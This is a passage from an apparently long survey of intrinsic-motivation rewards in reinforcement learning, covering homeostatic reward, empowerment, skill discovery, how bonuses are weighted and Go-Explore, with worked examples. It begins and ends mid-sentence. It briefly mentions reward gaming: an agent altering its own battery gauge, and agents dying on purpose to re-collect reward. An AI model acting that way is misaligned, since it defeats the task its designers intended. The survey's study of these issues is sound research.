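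Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that an agent has high built-in confidence in some predictions, such as having enough glucose in the blood, so it acts to make them true. Other expectations can temporarily outweigh these, as in a hunger strike. They say the theory is testable because, once we specify the organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-term error. But unless researchers can establish those expectations independently of the behaviour they are meant to explain, this doesn't answer the charge that the theory is empty.

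The same issue arises when designing an agent, because its built-in expectations act as a task reward. Berseth and colleagues showed this in *Tetris* by initializing the density with a picture of a desired board, such as a checkerboard. The agent then arranged its pieces to resemble the picture.

### Homeostatic reward

Another way to keep an agent out of the dark room is to reward it for meeting its needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define primary rewards as outcomes that fulfil physiological needs. As *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* summarises their theory, the body's internal state, H, is a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable, such as temperature. The drive, D, is the distance from that point to the desired one. The reward is the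 reduction in drive:

r_t = D(H_t) − D(H_{t+1})

Suppose a robot's only need is to keep its battery at 80%. Charging from 30% to 50% reduces the drive from 50 to 30 and gives a reward of 20. Charging from 80% to 100% gives a reward of −20, so the reward for charging depends on how much charge the robot already has.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking such rewards is equivalent to seeking physiological stability. Adding up the discounted rewards shows why:

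G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its initial drive, D₀, so if γ is below 1, it maximises its return by keeping later drives small.

A homeostatic reward differs from a reward for predictability. A battery that stays flat is predictable, so a SMiRL agent would learn to expect it, while a homeostatic agent would keep trying to charge it. The flickering screen lowers a SMiRL agent's reward, but it changes a homeostatic agent's reward only if it affects the battery. The two rewards agree if the designer replaces SMiRL's changing density with a fixed bell curve centred on the set level of 80%, because surprise then increases with distance from that level. Either way, somebody has to choose the level, and an agent that could alter its own battery gauge could get the reward without charging.

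### Two policies in one body

Some designs reward both seeking and avoiding surprise. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which two policies take turns controlling one agent. The Explore policy acts for a number of steps, then the Control policy takes over. Control earns log p_θ(o) for each observation o during its turn, much as in SMiRL. Explore receives the negative of Control's total reward, assigned to Explore's last step before the handover. Explore therefore gains nothing from a television that Control can walk away from, and has to find situations that Control has not yet learned to make less surprising.

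The mathematics assumes that no two states can produce the same observation. The entropy of the observations then has two parts:

H(o) = (average noise in each state) + H(s)

An agent that maximises the total visits each state in proportion to eʰ, where h is the noise in that state, measured in nats. It would spend four times as long with a screen that shows one of four pictures at random as with a blank one, and a thousand times as long if there were a thousand pictures. Fickinger and colleagues use this to explain why RND gets distracted. The explanation is idealised, because RND's reward for a small set of pictures fades in practice.

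If Control can always reach one of the quietest states, the noise term is the same wherever Explore leaves the agent, so Explore can maximise only the variety of states. Fickinger and colleagues assume that the agent can reach such a quiet state with certainty in T steps from any state, and prove that every state is then within T steps of one the agent visits. This doesn't guarantee that the agent visits every state, and it guarantees little if T is large.

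In grid worlds with four rooms, some empty and some with flashing lights, the paired policies explored all four during training. SMiRL agents stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face the wall. In one sequence, Control learned to go to a dark room, then Explore learned to return to the noise, and then Control learned to lock the door. The researchers also trained agents on four Atari games without using the score. The paired policies scored higher than RND, SMiRL and two other methods in three of the games. SMiRL did best in the fourth, *Freeway*, where the player crosses a busy road.

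### Choosing a direction

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, use a single agent that either raises or lowers surprise for a whole episode. A bandit algorithm, which learns which of several options pays best, makes the choice. Its feedback after each episode is

f = |H − H_random| / H_random

Here H is the entropy of the states in the episode, and H_random is the same quantity for an agent that acts at random. If H_random is 10, and H is 16 when the agent raises surprise and 8 when it lowers surprise, the feedback is 0.6 for raising and 0.2 for lowering, so the bandit learns to choose raising. The idea is that an agent whose entropy differs greatly from that of random play must be controlling something.

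The agent learned to raise surprise in a static maze, where it found the goal, and to lower it in *Tetris*, where it survived. In a third game, it had to catch randomly moving butterflies, and catching them reduced surprise. On a large map with few butterflies, it chose to reduce surprise and caught more than half. On a small map, raising and lowering surprise took the agent about equally far from random play, and it settled on raising surprise, which meant avoiding the butterflies. It also avoided them on a large map crowded with butterflies. Random play already caught many there, so the agent had more control over surprise when it avoided them, even though its task was to catch them.

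In the Atari version of *Freeway*, the agent that only minimised surprise scored zero, although SMiRL had done best on this game in tests by Fickinger and colleagues. A player who never leaves the kerb avoids the cars but scores nothing, so modest differences in training might lead to either result. The two teams used different learning algorithms, and neither investigated the discrepancy.

### Rewarding regular patterns

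An agent can also look for order in a single scene, whether or not it has seen the scene before. Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023), in *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, describe a scene as a collection of symbols and reward repetition among them:

r_reg = Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the symbols that equal x, so the reward is the negative entropy of the description. In the main experiments, each symbol was the absolute horizontal offset between two blocks, rounded. Three scattered blocks have three different offsets, so the reward is −1.58 bits. In an evenly spaced row, two of the three offsets are equal, and the reward is −0.92 bits. In a tower, all three offsets are zero, and the reward is 0, the maximum.

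On its own, this reward led to a version of the dark room problem. A simulated robot arm would line up its blocks and then leave them alone for the rest of the episode so as not to spoil the line. Sancaktar and colleagues therefore added a reward for disagreement among several world models:

r_int = r_reg + λ · r_dis

With λ = 0.1, the robot played with six blocks and trained its world models on the results. It then used those models to plan tasks it had not practised. The table gives its success rates over five runs.

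| Task | Both rewards | Regularity only | Disagreement only | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of 3 | 75% | 64% | 40% | 7% |
| Two towers of 2 | 77% | 62% | 52% | 14% |
| Pyramid of 5 | 49% | 25% | 14% | 2% |
| Pyramid of 6 | 18% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Picking and placing | 90% | 74% | 90% | 91% |
| Throwing | 32% | 21% | 49% | 42% |
| Flipping | 63% | 65% | 73% | 82% |

The combination did best on every building task, though planning with a perfect simulator built the six-block pyramid 81% of the time. But the robot got less practice at chaotic movements and was worse at throwing. The choice of description also helped, because the offsets ignored height, which made a tower the most regular arrangement possible. When the researchers included height, a row on the ground scored as well as a tower. The reward thus contained some information about the tasks that followed, much as built-in expectations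 do for an animal.

### Does the success of curiosity count against prediction-error theories?

Designers have more often rewarded surprise than penalised it, and rewarding it has helped agents in games with sparse rewards. One can argue that this counts against theories in which brains minimise prediction error, because evolution faced a similar design problem and it would be odd if it had produced brains that do the opposite of what works. An animal penalised for prediction errors would still have a reason to learn, in order to avoid them, but it would have less reason to explore than an animal that enjoyed them.

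Defenders reply that the theories concern error in the long run. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences* that minimising long-term error naturally leads to curious actions, which take an agent out of the dark room. Schmidhuber's 1991 controller was similar in that its policy sought out errors that its world model then learned to remove. If this argument is right, these theories predict the success of curiosity rewards, which counts only against a version in which agents avoid every error as it arises.

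Cases where surprise brings no later improvement are harder to explain. Sun and Firestone mention rollercoasters and poetry. In the experiment by Modirshanechi and colleagues, some people kept returning to a random set of pictures after finding the best prize, which may be another example. A defender can say that such people expect a certain amount of novelty, but this again relies on expectations that could explain anything.

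Results in reinforcement learning are also more mixed than the argument assumes. Curiosity did well in games where little happens unless the player acts, but SMiRL did better in *Tetris* and the cliff task. We therefore can't infer much from artificial agents about what evolution favoured unless we also know how unstable ancestral environments were. Predictable behaviour is weak evidence that an agent is rewarded for avoiding surprise, because an agent with almost any goal will repeat what works once it knows its surroundings.

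## How can the discovery of a stable action sequence be rewarded?

In the room with the lamp, the screen and the box, the agent opens the box every time it pulls the lever, turns the knob and tries the lid. This action sequence is stable because the agent gets the same result whenever it repeats the actions in similar circumstances. To use this stability, the agent must also be able to predict the result and store the sequence so that it can carry it out later as one unit.

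Waiting also meets all of these conditions, so a reward for stability alone would bring back the dark room problem. The designer needs a further condition to identify which results are worth producing, and researchers have tried very different ones.

### Skills as options

The usual way to store a skill as one unit is to make it an option. Barto and Şimşek's *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* defines an option as a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a probability of stopping in each state. An option for opening the box can start whenever the box is closed. Its policy is to operate the lever, then the knob, then the lid, and it stops when the box opens. A single action also counts as an option, which always stops after one step.

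An option is more flexible than a list of actions because its policy responds to the current state. If something resets the lever halfway through, an agent following the option's policy can go back to the lever, while an agent following a list continues with the next action and fails.

The agent also learns a model of each option, which predicts where the option will end and how soon:

P(s′ | s, o) = sum over k of γᵏ · (probability that option o, started in s, ends in s′ after k steps)

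An option scores higher if it works more often or takes fewer steps. With γ = 0.9, an option that always opens the box in three steps scores 0.73. It would score 0.36 if it worked only half the time, and 0.53 if it always worked but took six steps.

### The playroom agent

The agent that Singh and colleagues built in 2004 creates its own options. It lives in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and two blocks that turn music on and off. It has an eye, a hand and a marker, which it moves from object to object. It learns as follows:

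1. The designer decides in advance which events are salient, meaning worth noticing. Here they are changes in light and sound.
2. The first time a salient event occurs, the agent creates an option for producing that event, along with a model of the option.
3. Each time the event occurs, the agent receives a reward that depends on how badly the model predicted it.
4. This reward affects only the agent's choice of what to do next. The option's own policy learns from reaching its goal.
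5. Every option learns from any action it could itself have chosen, so the agent can improve several skills at once.

The reward in step 3, as Singh and colleagues write it, is

r_int = τ[1 − Pᵒ(s′ | s)]

Here Pᵒ is the option model's prediction for the state the agent has just reached, and τ scales the reward. Suppose that opening the box is salient, that τ is 1, and that each opening closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the model's prediction and certainty. The agent receives a reward of 1 for the first opening, 0.8 for the second, 0.41 for the fifth and 0.01 for the twentieth. The total reward cannot exceed 5, however often the agent opens the box.

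Prediction failure and stability are two stages of one process here. The reward fades with practice, as it does for Schmidhuber's 1991 controller, but this agent is also practising a skill. By the time the reward is gone, the agent can open the box reliably, and it keeps the option for doing so.

The hardest event in the playroom was making the monkey cry out, which happened only if the bell rang while the room was dark and the music was on. Because the blocks all looked grey in the dark, the agent had to turn on the light to find the blue block, press it to start the music, turn the light off again and kick the ball into the bell, which took 14 actions in all. It learned the simple skills first, starting with the light. It kept using the switch after the reward had faded, because it needed light to start the music. It mastered harder skills after only a few rewards, since it could build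 them from skills it already had.

Singh and colleagues then gave agents a task reward only for making the monkey cry out. On average over 100 runs, an agent that also received the intrinsic reward took far fewer steps between successes than one that received only the task reward.

This design depends heavily on the list of salient events. If changes of picture on our screen were salient, the model could never give the next picture a probability above 1/4, and each press would keep earning at least 0.75τ. The playroom agent avoids the noisy TV problem partly because its list doesn't include a television. Singh and colleagues concede that rewarding unexpected salient events is only one of the simplest possibilities and can't account for what makes many kinds of exploration interesting.

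### Was it the reward or the skills?

The playroom agent with the intrinsic reward also had options, so the result does not show which of them helped. Barto and Şimşek separated the two by comparing three agents on the monkey task. The first used only basic actions, the second also learned skills, and the third learned skills and received the intrinsic reward. Learning skills helped greatly. Adding the intrinsic reward gave no further benefit, and giving it a large weight slowed learning.

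One reason they found was that the agent kept valuing certain actions long after the reward for them had disappeared, which they jokingly compare to obsessive-compulsive behaviour. The other was that the reward had little influence on actions more than a few steps before the salient event.

They then tried rewarding improvements in the option models instead:

r_int = sum over options, starting states s and goal states s′ of [P_now(s′ | s, o) − P_before(s′ | s, o)]

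For any one start and goal, these rewards can't add up to more than 1. In a simpler playroom where starting the music was the only salient event, they helped at first. Later they distracted the agent, which kept collecting rewards for changes in its model when it could have been making the monkey cry out.

Barto and Şimşek reply that a single task is the wrong test of such a reward, because its purpose is to build skills for many future tasks. This is reasonable, but their experiments did not test the reward across many tasks. The experiments do show that skills can be useful even when rewarding their discovery is not.

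### Fixed values and growing sequences

*An intrinsically-motivated schema mechanism to model and simulate emergent cognition* (Georgeon and Ritter, 2011) describes an agent that builds sequences without any reward for prediction. Its basic unit is the interaction, which is an action together with its result. Moving forward successfully and moving forward into a wall are different interactions. The designer gives each interaction a fixed value. In the first experiment, moving forward successfully was worth 5, hitting a wall −5, turning −1, touching a wall −1 and touching an empty square 0.

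The agent records pairs of successive interactions and weights each pair by how often it has occurred. When the first half of a pair has just happened, the second half becomes a candidate for what to do next, with a strength equal to the pair's weight times the second half's value. The agent adds up the strengths for each candidate and chooses the one with the highest total. A pair's value is the sum of the values of its halves. Once a pair has occurred four times, the agent can carry it out as a unit and use it as part of a longer sequence. If any step has an unexpected result, the agent stops the sequence.

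To trace this on the box, suppose that every action gives a reward of −1, except that trying the lid gives a reward of 8 when the box opens.

1. The agent happens to pull the lever, turn the knob and open the lid. It records "knob, then lid opens", worth 7, and "lever, then (knob, then lid opens)", worth 6.
2. The next time it pulls the lever, the longer record proposes the knob-and-lid pair with strength 7. The pair is still too new to run as a unit, so the agent takes only its first step and turns the knob.
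3. The agent now has to decide whether to try the lid. If it has previously tried the lid three times after the knob without using the lever, those failures count −3 against the one success at 8. The total is 5, so it tries the lid and the box opens.
4. After four openings, the agent can run knob and lid as a unit whenever it has pulled the lever.
5. It can then link the full sequence to whatever came before the lever, such as the previous opening, and run all three actions as a unit. Later it combines two openings into a sequence worth 12, then four into one worth 24.

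A stable action sequence gains an advantage here without any reward for its discovery, because its successes all add to the same weight. A sequence with varying results has its weight spread over several records.

Georgeon and Ritter ran their agent 100 times on a small loop of squares surrounded by walls. It settled into a repeating sequence after about 72 decisions on average. This sequence was worth 1.92 per step, compared with −0.93 without learning and −0.38 when the agent could learn pairs but nothing longer. In most runs, the agent learned to touch the square ahead before moving, since touching a wall carries a much smaller penalty than hitting one. But it found the best sequence (forward, forward, turn) in only 22 runs. It could not detect whether a better sequence existed, and it got stuck in ever longer repetitions of the same cycle.

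The fixed values matter as much as the playroom's list of events. When Georgeon and Ritter gave turning a positive value, the agent learned to spin in place forever. In our room, a positive value for flipping the lamp switch would similarly teach the agent to keep flipping it.

Researchers in this tradition call the approach interactional motivation. According to the IDEAL Course's *Interactional motivation in agents and robots*, a designer who wants the agent to seek food gives a positive value to biting something and tasting good food, without specifying which objects are food. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead reward states in which the agent has reached food, although a standard reward function can also depend on an action and its result. The more important difference is that the schema agent does not need to identify the state of its environment. It uses its memory of recent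 interactions instead.

*Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Hadfi, 2018) compared an agent of this kind with one that used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each searched for food in a maze where 20 new pieces appeared every 200 time steps. The Q-learning agent received a reward of 5 for reaching food and −9 for hitting an obstacle. The other agent received 10 for a successful step, −1 for a failed one and −0.3 for a turn.

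With sequences limited to two interactions, the interactional agent scored between 50 and 60, while the Q-learning agent, which could see only two squares ahead, scored about 20. The Q-learning agent improved as it saw further and overtook the interactional agent, which got worse as its sequences grew longer. The longer sequences took a long time to carry out and evaluate, and kept the agent in poor areas. Choosing half of its interactions at random helped it escape those areas.

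The interactional agent's values do not include food. The agent was rewarded for walking, and it ate what it walked over. Its early lead therefore shows that walking a lot is a good way to forage when food appears everywhere and an agent can't see far. The two agents' curves also do not correspond exactly, because sequence length and range of vision are different quantities.

*Interacting with Other Agents Without a-priori Knowledge*, a more recent paper by Gay, Suro and Jamont, describes an agent of this type that keeps the inborn values but adds a curiosity mechanism based on prediction. When the agent is unsure whether an interaction will succeed, it tries the interaction to find out. As its confidence rises, it shifts to the interactions it values.

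### Empowerment

A designer who does not want to list events or set values can reward control in general. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, measures how much an agent could influence what it will observe. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) gives the one-step version:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

I is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that the action gives about the next observation. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over actions. The maximizing distribution is used only to score the state, and *Empowerment* (2013) points out that it differs from how an empowerment-driven agent behaves.

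If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results. According to *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), the agent then heads for the state from which it can reach the most future states. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that empowerment is zero where every action leads to the same next state.

Randomness reduces empowerment. With only the lamp to control, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. With only the screen, it has 0.56 bits, because a new picture shows that the agent pressed the button, but the agent can't choose which picture appears. If four buttons each produced a different picture, the agent would have 2 bits.

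The box shows a weakness of one-step empowerment. Suppose the agent observes only the lamp and the box. In most states, its next action can either change the lamp or leave everything as it is, which gives 1 bit. Just after it has used the lever and the knob, it can also open the box, which gives three possible results and 1.58 bits. An agent rewarded for one-step empowerment would therefore pull the lever and turn the knob repeatedly. It would never open the box, because that would only delay its return to the state in which it could. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) restates Klyubin and colleagues' original definition, which covers sequences of several actions and uses the state they end in. With sequences of three actions, every state of this room scores 1.58 bits, so the agent has no reason to do anything.

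Empowerment also depends on what the designer lets the agent sense. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. If the sensor leaves out the box, control over the box adds nothing to the agent's empowerment. Calculating empowerment exactly takes a lot of computation, so large applications rely on approximations.

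### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Empowerment rewards an agent for having choices, even if it never uses them. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, reward it for actually doing different things. They define a skill as a policy that changes the state of the environment in a consistent way. In their method, DIAYN, the agent draws a label z at random at the start of each episode and lets the label guide its actions throughout. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the label from the states the agent visits. The reward is

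r_int = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here q is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct label, and p is the probability of that label before the state is known. With four equally likely labels and base-2 logarithms, the reward is 2 bits when the discriminator assigns the correct label a probability of 1, and 0 when it assigns all four labels equal probability. The discriminator's input does not include actions, so two skills must lead to different states to be rewarded.

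Without any task reward, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk in many curves, though never in a straight line. In several benchmark environments, one of the skills happened to solve the task. When Eysenbach and colleagues took the best skill for each of three tasks and trained it further on the task reward, it learned faster than a policy trained from scratch.

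But skills can be easy to tell apart without being useful. In our room, skill 1 could press the button until the first picture appears and then wait, skill 2 could do the same for the second picture, and so on. These four skills would earn close to the maximum reward, and the agent would have no reason to open the box. Eysenbach and colleagues recognise that the discriminator needs only a slight difference between states, so they make each skill act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable, which pushes the skills into separate regions. This favours skills that are far apart, but they may still not be useful.

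### Skills with predictable results

A discriminator may recognise a skill even if its exact effects are unpredictable. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, reports that DIAYN can find skills with unpredictable effects, which are hard to chain together. An agent can't plan a second skill if it doesn't know where the first will leave it.

Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, therefore reward the agent for predictable results. Their method, DADS, trains a model q that predicts the next state from the current state and the skill:

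r_int = log [ q(s′ | s, z) / average of q(s′ | s, zᵢ) over randomly drawn skills zᵢ ]

The reward is high when the model assigns the result a high probability under the current skill but a low probability under most others. If the probability is 0.8 under the current skill and 0.2 on average across skills, the reward is 2 bits.

The formula favours predictability less than one might expect, because it depends on a ratio. Suppose that only one of four skills ever presses the screen button. A new picture has a probability of 1/4 under that skill and 1/16 on average, so it earns 2 bits, the same as a perfectly predictable result that no other skill produces. A random result loses reward only when another skill might also have produced it, so in theory an agent can earn nearly the full reward from an unpredictable skill that cannot be mistaken for another.

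DADS has a practical advantage because it learns a model of each skill along with the skill itself. Given a task, the agent uses the model to predict where several sequences of skills would lead, then starts on the best one. It follows each skill for several steps, so a short plan covers a long time. Sharma and colleagues' simulated humanoid followed a series of goals this way without further training, and planning with skills did much better than standard planning with single actions.

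However, an agent can do this only with the skills it has found. *Predictable MDP Abstraction for Unsupervised Model-Based RL* (2023) criticises DADS for not aiming to cover the full range of states and actions. Skills may be predictable and distinct but still leave out most of what the agent could do.

### Compressible action sequences

The agent can also ignore results and look for patterns in its own actions. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, start from the observation that walking and running repeat the same movements. They add a preference for such repetition to the task reward:

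r = r_ext − α[log π(a | s) − log φ(a | previous actions)]

Here π is the policy, and φ is a sequence model that predicts the next action from earlier actions but not the state. The first logarithm encourages some randomness in the policy, and the second rewards actions that fit the pattern so far. If the agent keeps repeating lever, knob, lid, the sequence model might give the next action a probability of 0.9, which is a log probability of −0.15 bits. If the agent picks among its six actions at random, the log probability is −2.58 bits.

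The version that uses a sequence model is called SPAC. A second version, LZ-SAC, replaces the sequence model with an ordinary file-compression program, and the agent is penalized for the extra length that each new action adds to the compressed record.

A sequence can be compressible without being stable in the sense of having a dependable result. Pressing the screen button forever is perfectly compressible, but its results are random. Waiting is also perfectly compressible. Only the task reward keeps the agent from settling on either.

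Saanum and colleagues tested both versions on eight simulated movement tasks. In most of them, LZ-SAC learned faster than the standard algorithm it was based on, and it never did worse. SPAC was best on two tasks, but in the hopping, running and walking tasks its return was only about 75% of LZ-SAC's. Its behaviour had become too simple, with some joint controls held constant and others switching between two extremes. In five of the eight tasks, though, SPAC earned the most reward per bit of information used. When noise was added to the observations, LZ-SAC still had the highest average return, although at the highest noise level its return fell to 28% of normal.

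Another experiment comes closer to testing stability. Each agent acted normally for 15 steps, and then the sequence model chose all the remaining actions without seeing the state. An action sequence that works without this information must have fairly dependable results. SPAC's learned sequence model generally collected the most reward, and the compression program did nearly as well in the running tasks, where repeating a pattern is enough to keep moving.

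### Separating the agent's own effects from coincidence

An agent may also credit its actions with changes that would have happened anyway. Xu and Triesch (2025), in *From Kicking to Causality*, studied this with a simulated version of a classic experiment, in which an infant learns that kicking one leg moves a toy mobile hanging overhead. Their Causal Action Influence Score compares what usually follows an action with what happens in general:

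r_int = W(p(h | a), p(h))

Here h is a compact description of what the agent sees next. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If the mobile moves 1 cm when the agent rests and 5 cm when it kicks, the distance between the two distributions is 4 cm. If the same random jiggling affects the mobile in both cases, both distributions spread out equally and the distance stays at 4 cm.

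The simulated infant could move or rest each of its 12 joints, and it acted for 2,500 steps. An invisible rope connected one limb to the mobile from step 501 to step 2,000. In calm conditions, the agent learned to move the connected limb whether its reward was the influence score, the distance the mobile travelled or the amount of visual change. When a strong random force acted on the mobile throughout, the rewards for movement and visual change stayed high whatever the agent did, and only the agent rewarded with the influence score learned which limb was connected.

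When Xu and Triesch added a reward for surprise, they also reproduced an "extinction burst", a temporary increase in kicking after the rope was gone. The agent had learned to expect the mobile to move, so it was surprising when the mobile stayed still. In the noisy condition, the burst appeared only when they combined this reward with the influence score, because agents without that score had not learned clearly what to expect.

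The score for a kick falls as the agent kicks more often, because the general distribution p(h) includes the results of the agent's own kicks. In the example above, an agent that kicks half the time earns 2 per kick, and one that kicks 90% of the time earns 0.4. This discourages endless repetition, but it also makes the score a poor measure of an effect's strength. Comparing the two distributions also doesn't always establish a cause. If the agent tended to kick when the mobile was already swinging, the distributions would differ even without a rope.

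An action can also have influence without having a dependable result. The screen in our example changes its picture only when the agent presses the button, so pressing it earns a reward even though the new picture is random. The agent would earn nothing from a screen that changed at random whatever it did. The experiment also involved single movements and used a discount factor of only 0.1. With that discount factor, a reward of 1 for opening the box is worth 0.1 when the agent turns the knob and 0.01 when it pulls the lever, so the agent would have little reason to begin the sequence.

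## How is the added reward combined with the task's reward?

Most agents with a task learn from the weighted sum r = r_ext + β · r_int. But a β large enough to start the agent exploring may also keep it from finishing the task.

### Too little and too much

In our room, suppose that opening the box earns a task reward of 1 and ends the episode, and that every action except waiting has a penalty of 0.01. The screen is unplugged, γ is 0.99, and the intrinsic reward is surprise in bits. If an agent has never touched the lever and its world model gives "moves" and "sticks" equal probability, the first pull earns 1 bit of intrinsic reward, so the combined reward for the pull is β − 0.01. If β is 0.001, pulling gives a negative reward, and the agent waits as it would without the bonus.

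An agent that already knows how to open the box gets a return of 0.95 by starting at once. Pressing the lamp switch first lowers that return by 0.01 for the press and about 0.0095 for the delay, so the agent presses the switch whenever β times the surprise is more than about 0.0195.

| β | Agent that has tried nothing yet | Agent that can open the box but has never used the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Waits | Opens the box at once |
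| 0.1 | Tries things out | Presses the switch 6 times first |
| 1 | Tries things out | Presses the switch 73 times first |

The surprise from the lamp shrinks, so the lamp only delays the agent. If we plug the screen back in, no fixed weight β works, because any value above about 0.01 keeps the agent at the screen button forever, and any lower value is too small to make it pull the lever.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built a small game with a similar trap. The agent earned 1 for each step it spent at a location at the top of the map, while dots in a corridor at the bottom changed position every episode. The dots distracted an agent with a Random Network Distillation (RND) bonus, and it earned less task reward than an agent with no bonus. Across 61 Atari games, RND had a 0.49 probability of beating training on the score alone.

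### Scaling and decay

RND already rescales its own bonus, and Chen and colleagues found that it did better when they also normalised the task reward. But β still needs tuning. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) tuned it by hand for several puzzles in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. For the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), they chose 0.1 in one puzzle and 0.000001 in another.

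The weight is also hard to choose by intuition. Chen and colleagues tried several weights in each of a few games, and none improved RND consistently. In *James Bond*, a large bonus worked better than a small one, even though researchers regard the game as easy to explore.

A designer can also start with a large β and lower it on a schedule. In our room, the agent would try the lever early and leave the screen once β had fallen below 0.01. Chen and colleagues found that a linear decay worked better than a constant weight, but a schedule requires the designer to guess when exploration should end. In *Carnival*, their adaptive method raised the relative weight of the bonus late in training, and the score jumped. Lowering β to zero protects the task, but Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that it does so by removing the bonus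 for part of the training.

### Two value estimates

Because the return is a sum, an agent can predict its two parts separately and add the predictions:

V = V_ext + V_int

When Burda and colleagues treated both rewards alike, one combined value estimate did slightly better than two separate ones. They had expected separate estimates to help even in this case, because the task reward stays the same during training while the intrinsic reward keeps changing.

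Separate estimates let the two rewards have different discount factors. A task reward 500 steps away counts for 0.7% of its value if γ = 0.99 and for 61% if γ = 0.999. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, raising the task's discount factor to 0.999 while leaving the intrinsic one at 0.99 greatly improved the score. Raising both lowered it, although agents with no task reward had found more rooms with the higher intrinsic discount factor. Burda and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

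### What happens at "game over"

The agent's return normally stops when the episode ends. With two value estimates, the designer can let the intrinsic return continue into the next episode, which changes how the agent treats death.

Ignoring discounting, suppose an agent can play safely for an intrinsic return of 3, or attempt a jump that succeeds one time in five and leads to a secret room worth 10. A failed jump kills it. If the return stops at death, the jump is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent plays safe. If the return continues after death, and starting again is worth 2.5, the jump is worth 2 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4, so the agent takes it. By dying, the agent now loses only the time it spends replaying parts of the game it already knows.

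In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, agents with no task reward and no signal that the game had ended still tended to avoid dying, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which was predictable and therefore unrewarding. The SMiRL agents in *Doom* had an incentive to die, because they were rewarded for reaching familiar states and the start was familiar.

The study removed the end-of-game signal because it reveals information about the task. In *Breakout*, for instance, an agent can get a high score if its only reward is 1 for every step it stays alive. If an experiment keeps the signal, learning attributed to "curiosity alone" may partly come from the signal.

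Burda and colleagues still cut off the task return at the end of each episode. Without this cut-off, an agent could collect a reward near the start of the game, die on purpose and collect it again. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents found more rooms when the intrinsic return continued across episodes than when both returns were cut off, but the average score was about the same.

### Detachment and derailment

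An intrinsic reward that fades also leaves nothing to guide the agent back to places it has only partly explored. Suppose an agent in a hall with two long corridors explores half of the left one, uses up the novelty there, and then happens to turn right and spend a long time in the right one. The unexplored half of the left corridor still holds plenty of intrinsic reward, but the explored half leading to it no longer does, and by now the policy may have changed so much that the agent can't get there. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues call this detachment in *First return, then explore* (2020).

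They call a second problem derailment. To explore beyond a distant place, an agent must first get back there, but most algorithms also take exploratory actions along the way. If the way back takes 50 steps, each step has a 5% chance of a wrong random action, and one wrong action is fatal, the agent arrives only 8% of the time.

Their method, Go-Explore, separates returning from exploring:

1. The agent groups similar states into cells and keeps an archive of every cell it has reached, along with the best action sequence that led there.
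2. It picks a cell from the archive, favouring promising ones.
3. It returns to that cell without exploring on the way, either by restoring a saved state of the simulator or by following a policy trained to reach chosen cells.
4. It explores from there, for example with random actions.
5. It adds any new cells to the archive, and replaces a stored sequence if it has found a shorter or higher-scoring one.

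Restoring a saved state guarantees that the agent gets back to it, but requires a simulator. This method also produces only a list of actions, which may fail as soon as anything random happens. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore used the lists as demonstrations to train a policy in a randomised version of the game. This training took so much computation that they ran it on only 11 of the 55 Atari games they explored.

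They also tested a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf. An agent rewarded for reaching rarely visited cells, defined as in Go-Explore, never completed the task in a billion frames. It received rewards for touching the object but didn't learn to grasp it reliably, which Ecoffet and colleagues attribute to derailment. Go-Explore found successful sequences for all four shelves with a fiftieth of the experience. The comparison somewhat favors Go-Explore, since only it could return directly to a state where the arm was already holding the object.

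In *First Go, then Post-Explore*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022) isolated one part of the idea by switching exploration after arrival on and off within a single algorithm. Agents that explored after arrival reached more varied states and performed better in a range of grid worlds and simulated movement tasks.

Fading rewards cause a related problem when the world changes, because an agent that has learned all about the lamp has no reason to check later whether the bulb still works. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes an alternative in which the value of a state grows with the time since the agent's last visit.

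### Potential-based shaping

None of these choices guarantees that the best policy for the combined reward is also the best policy for the task. A result that Andrew Ng and co-workers proved in 1999 gives such a guarantee, known as policy invariance, for one kind of added reward. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in it:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

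Over an episode of N steps, the discounted rewards add up to

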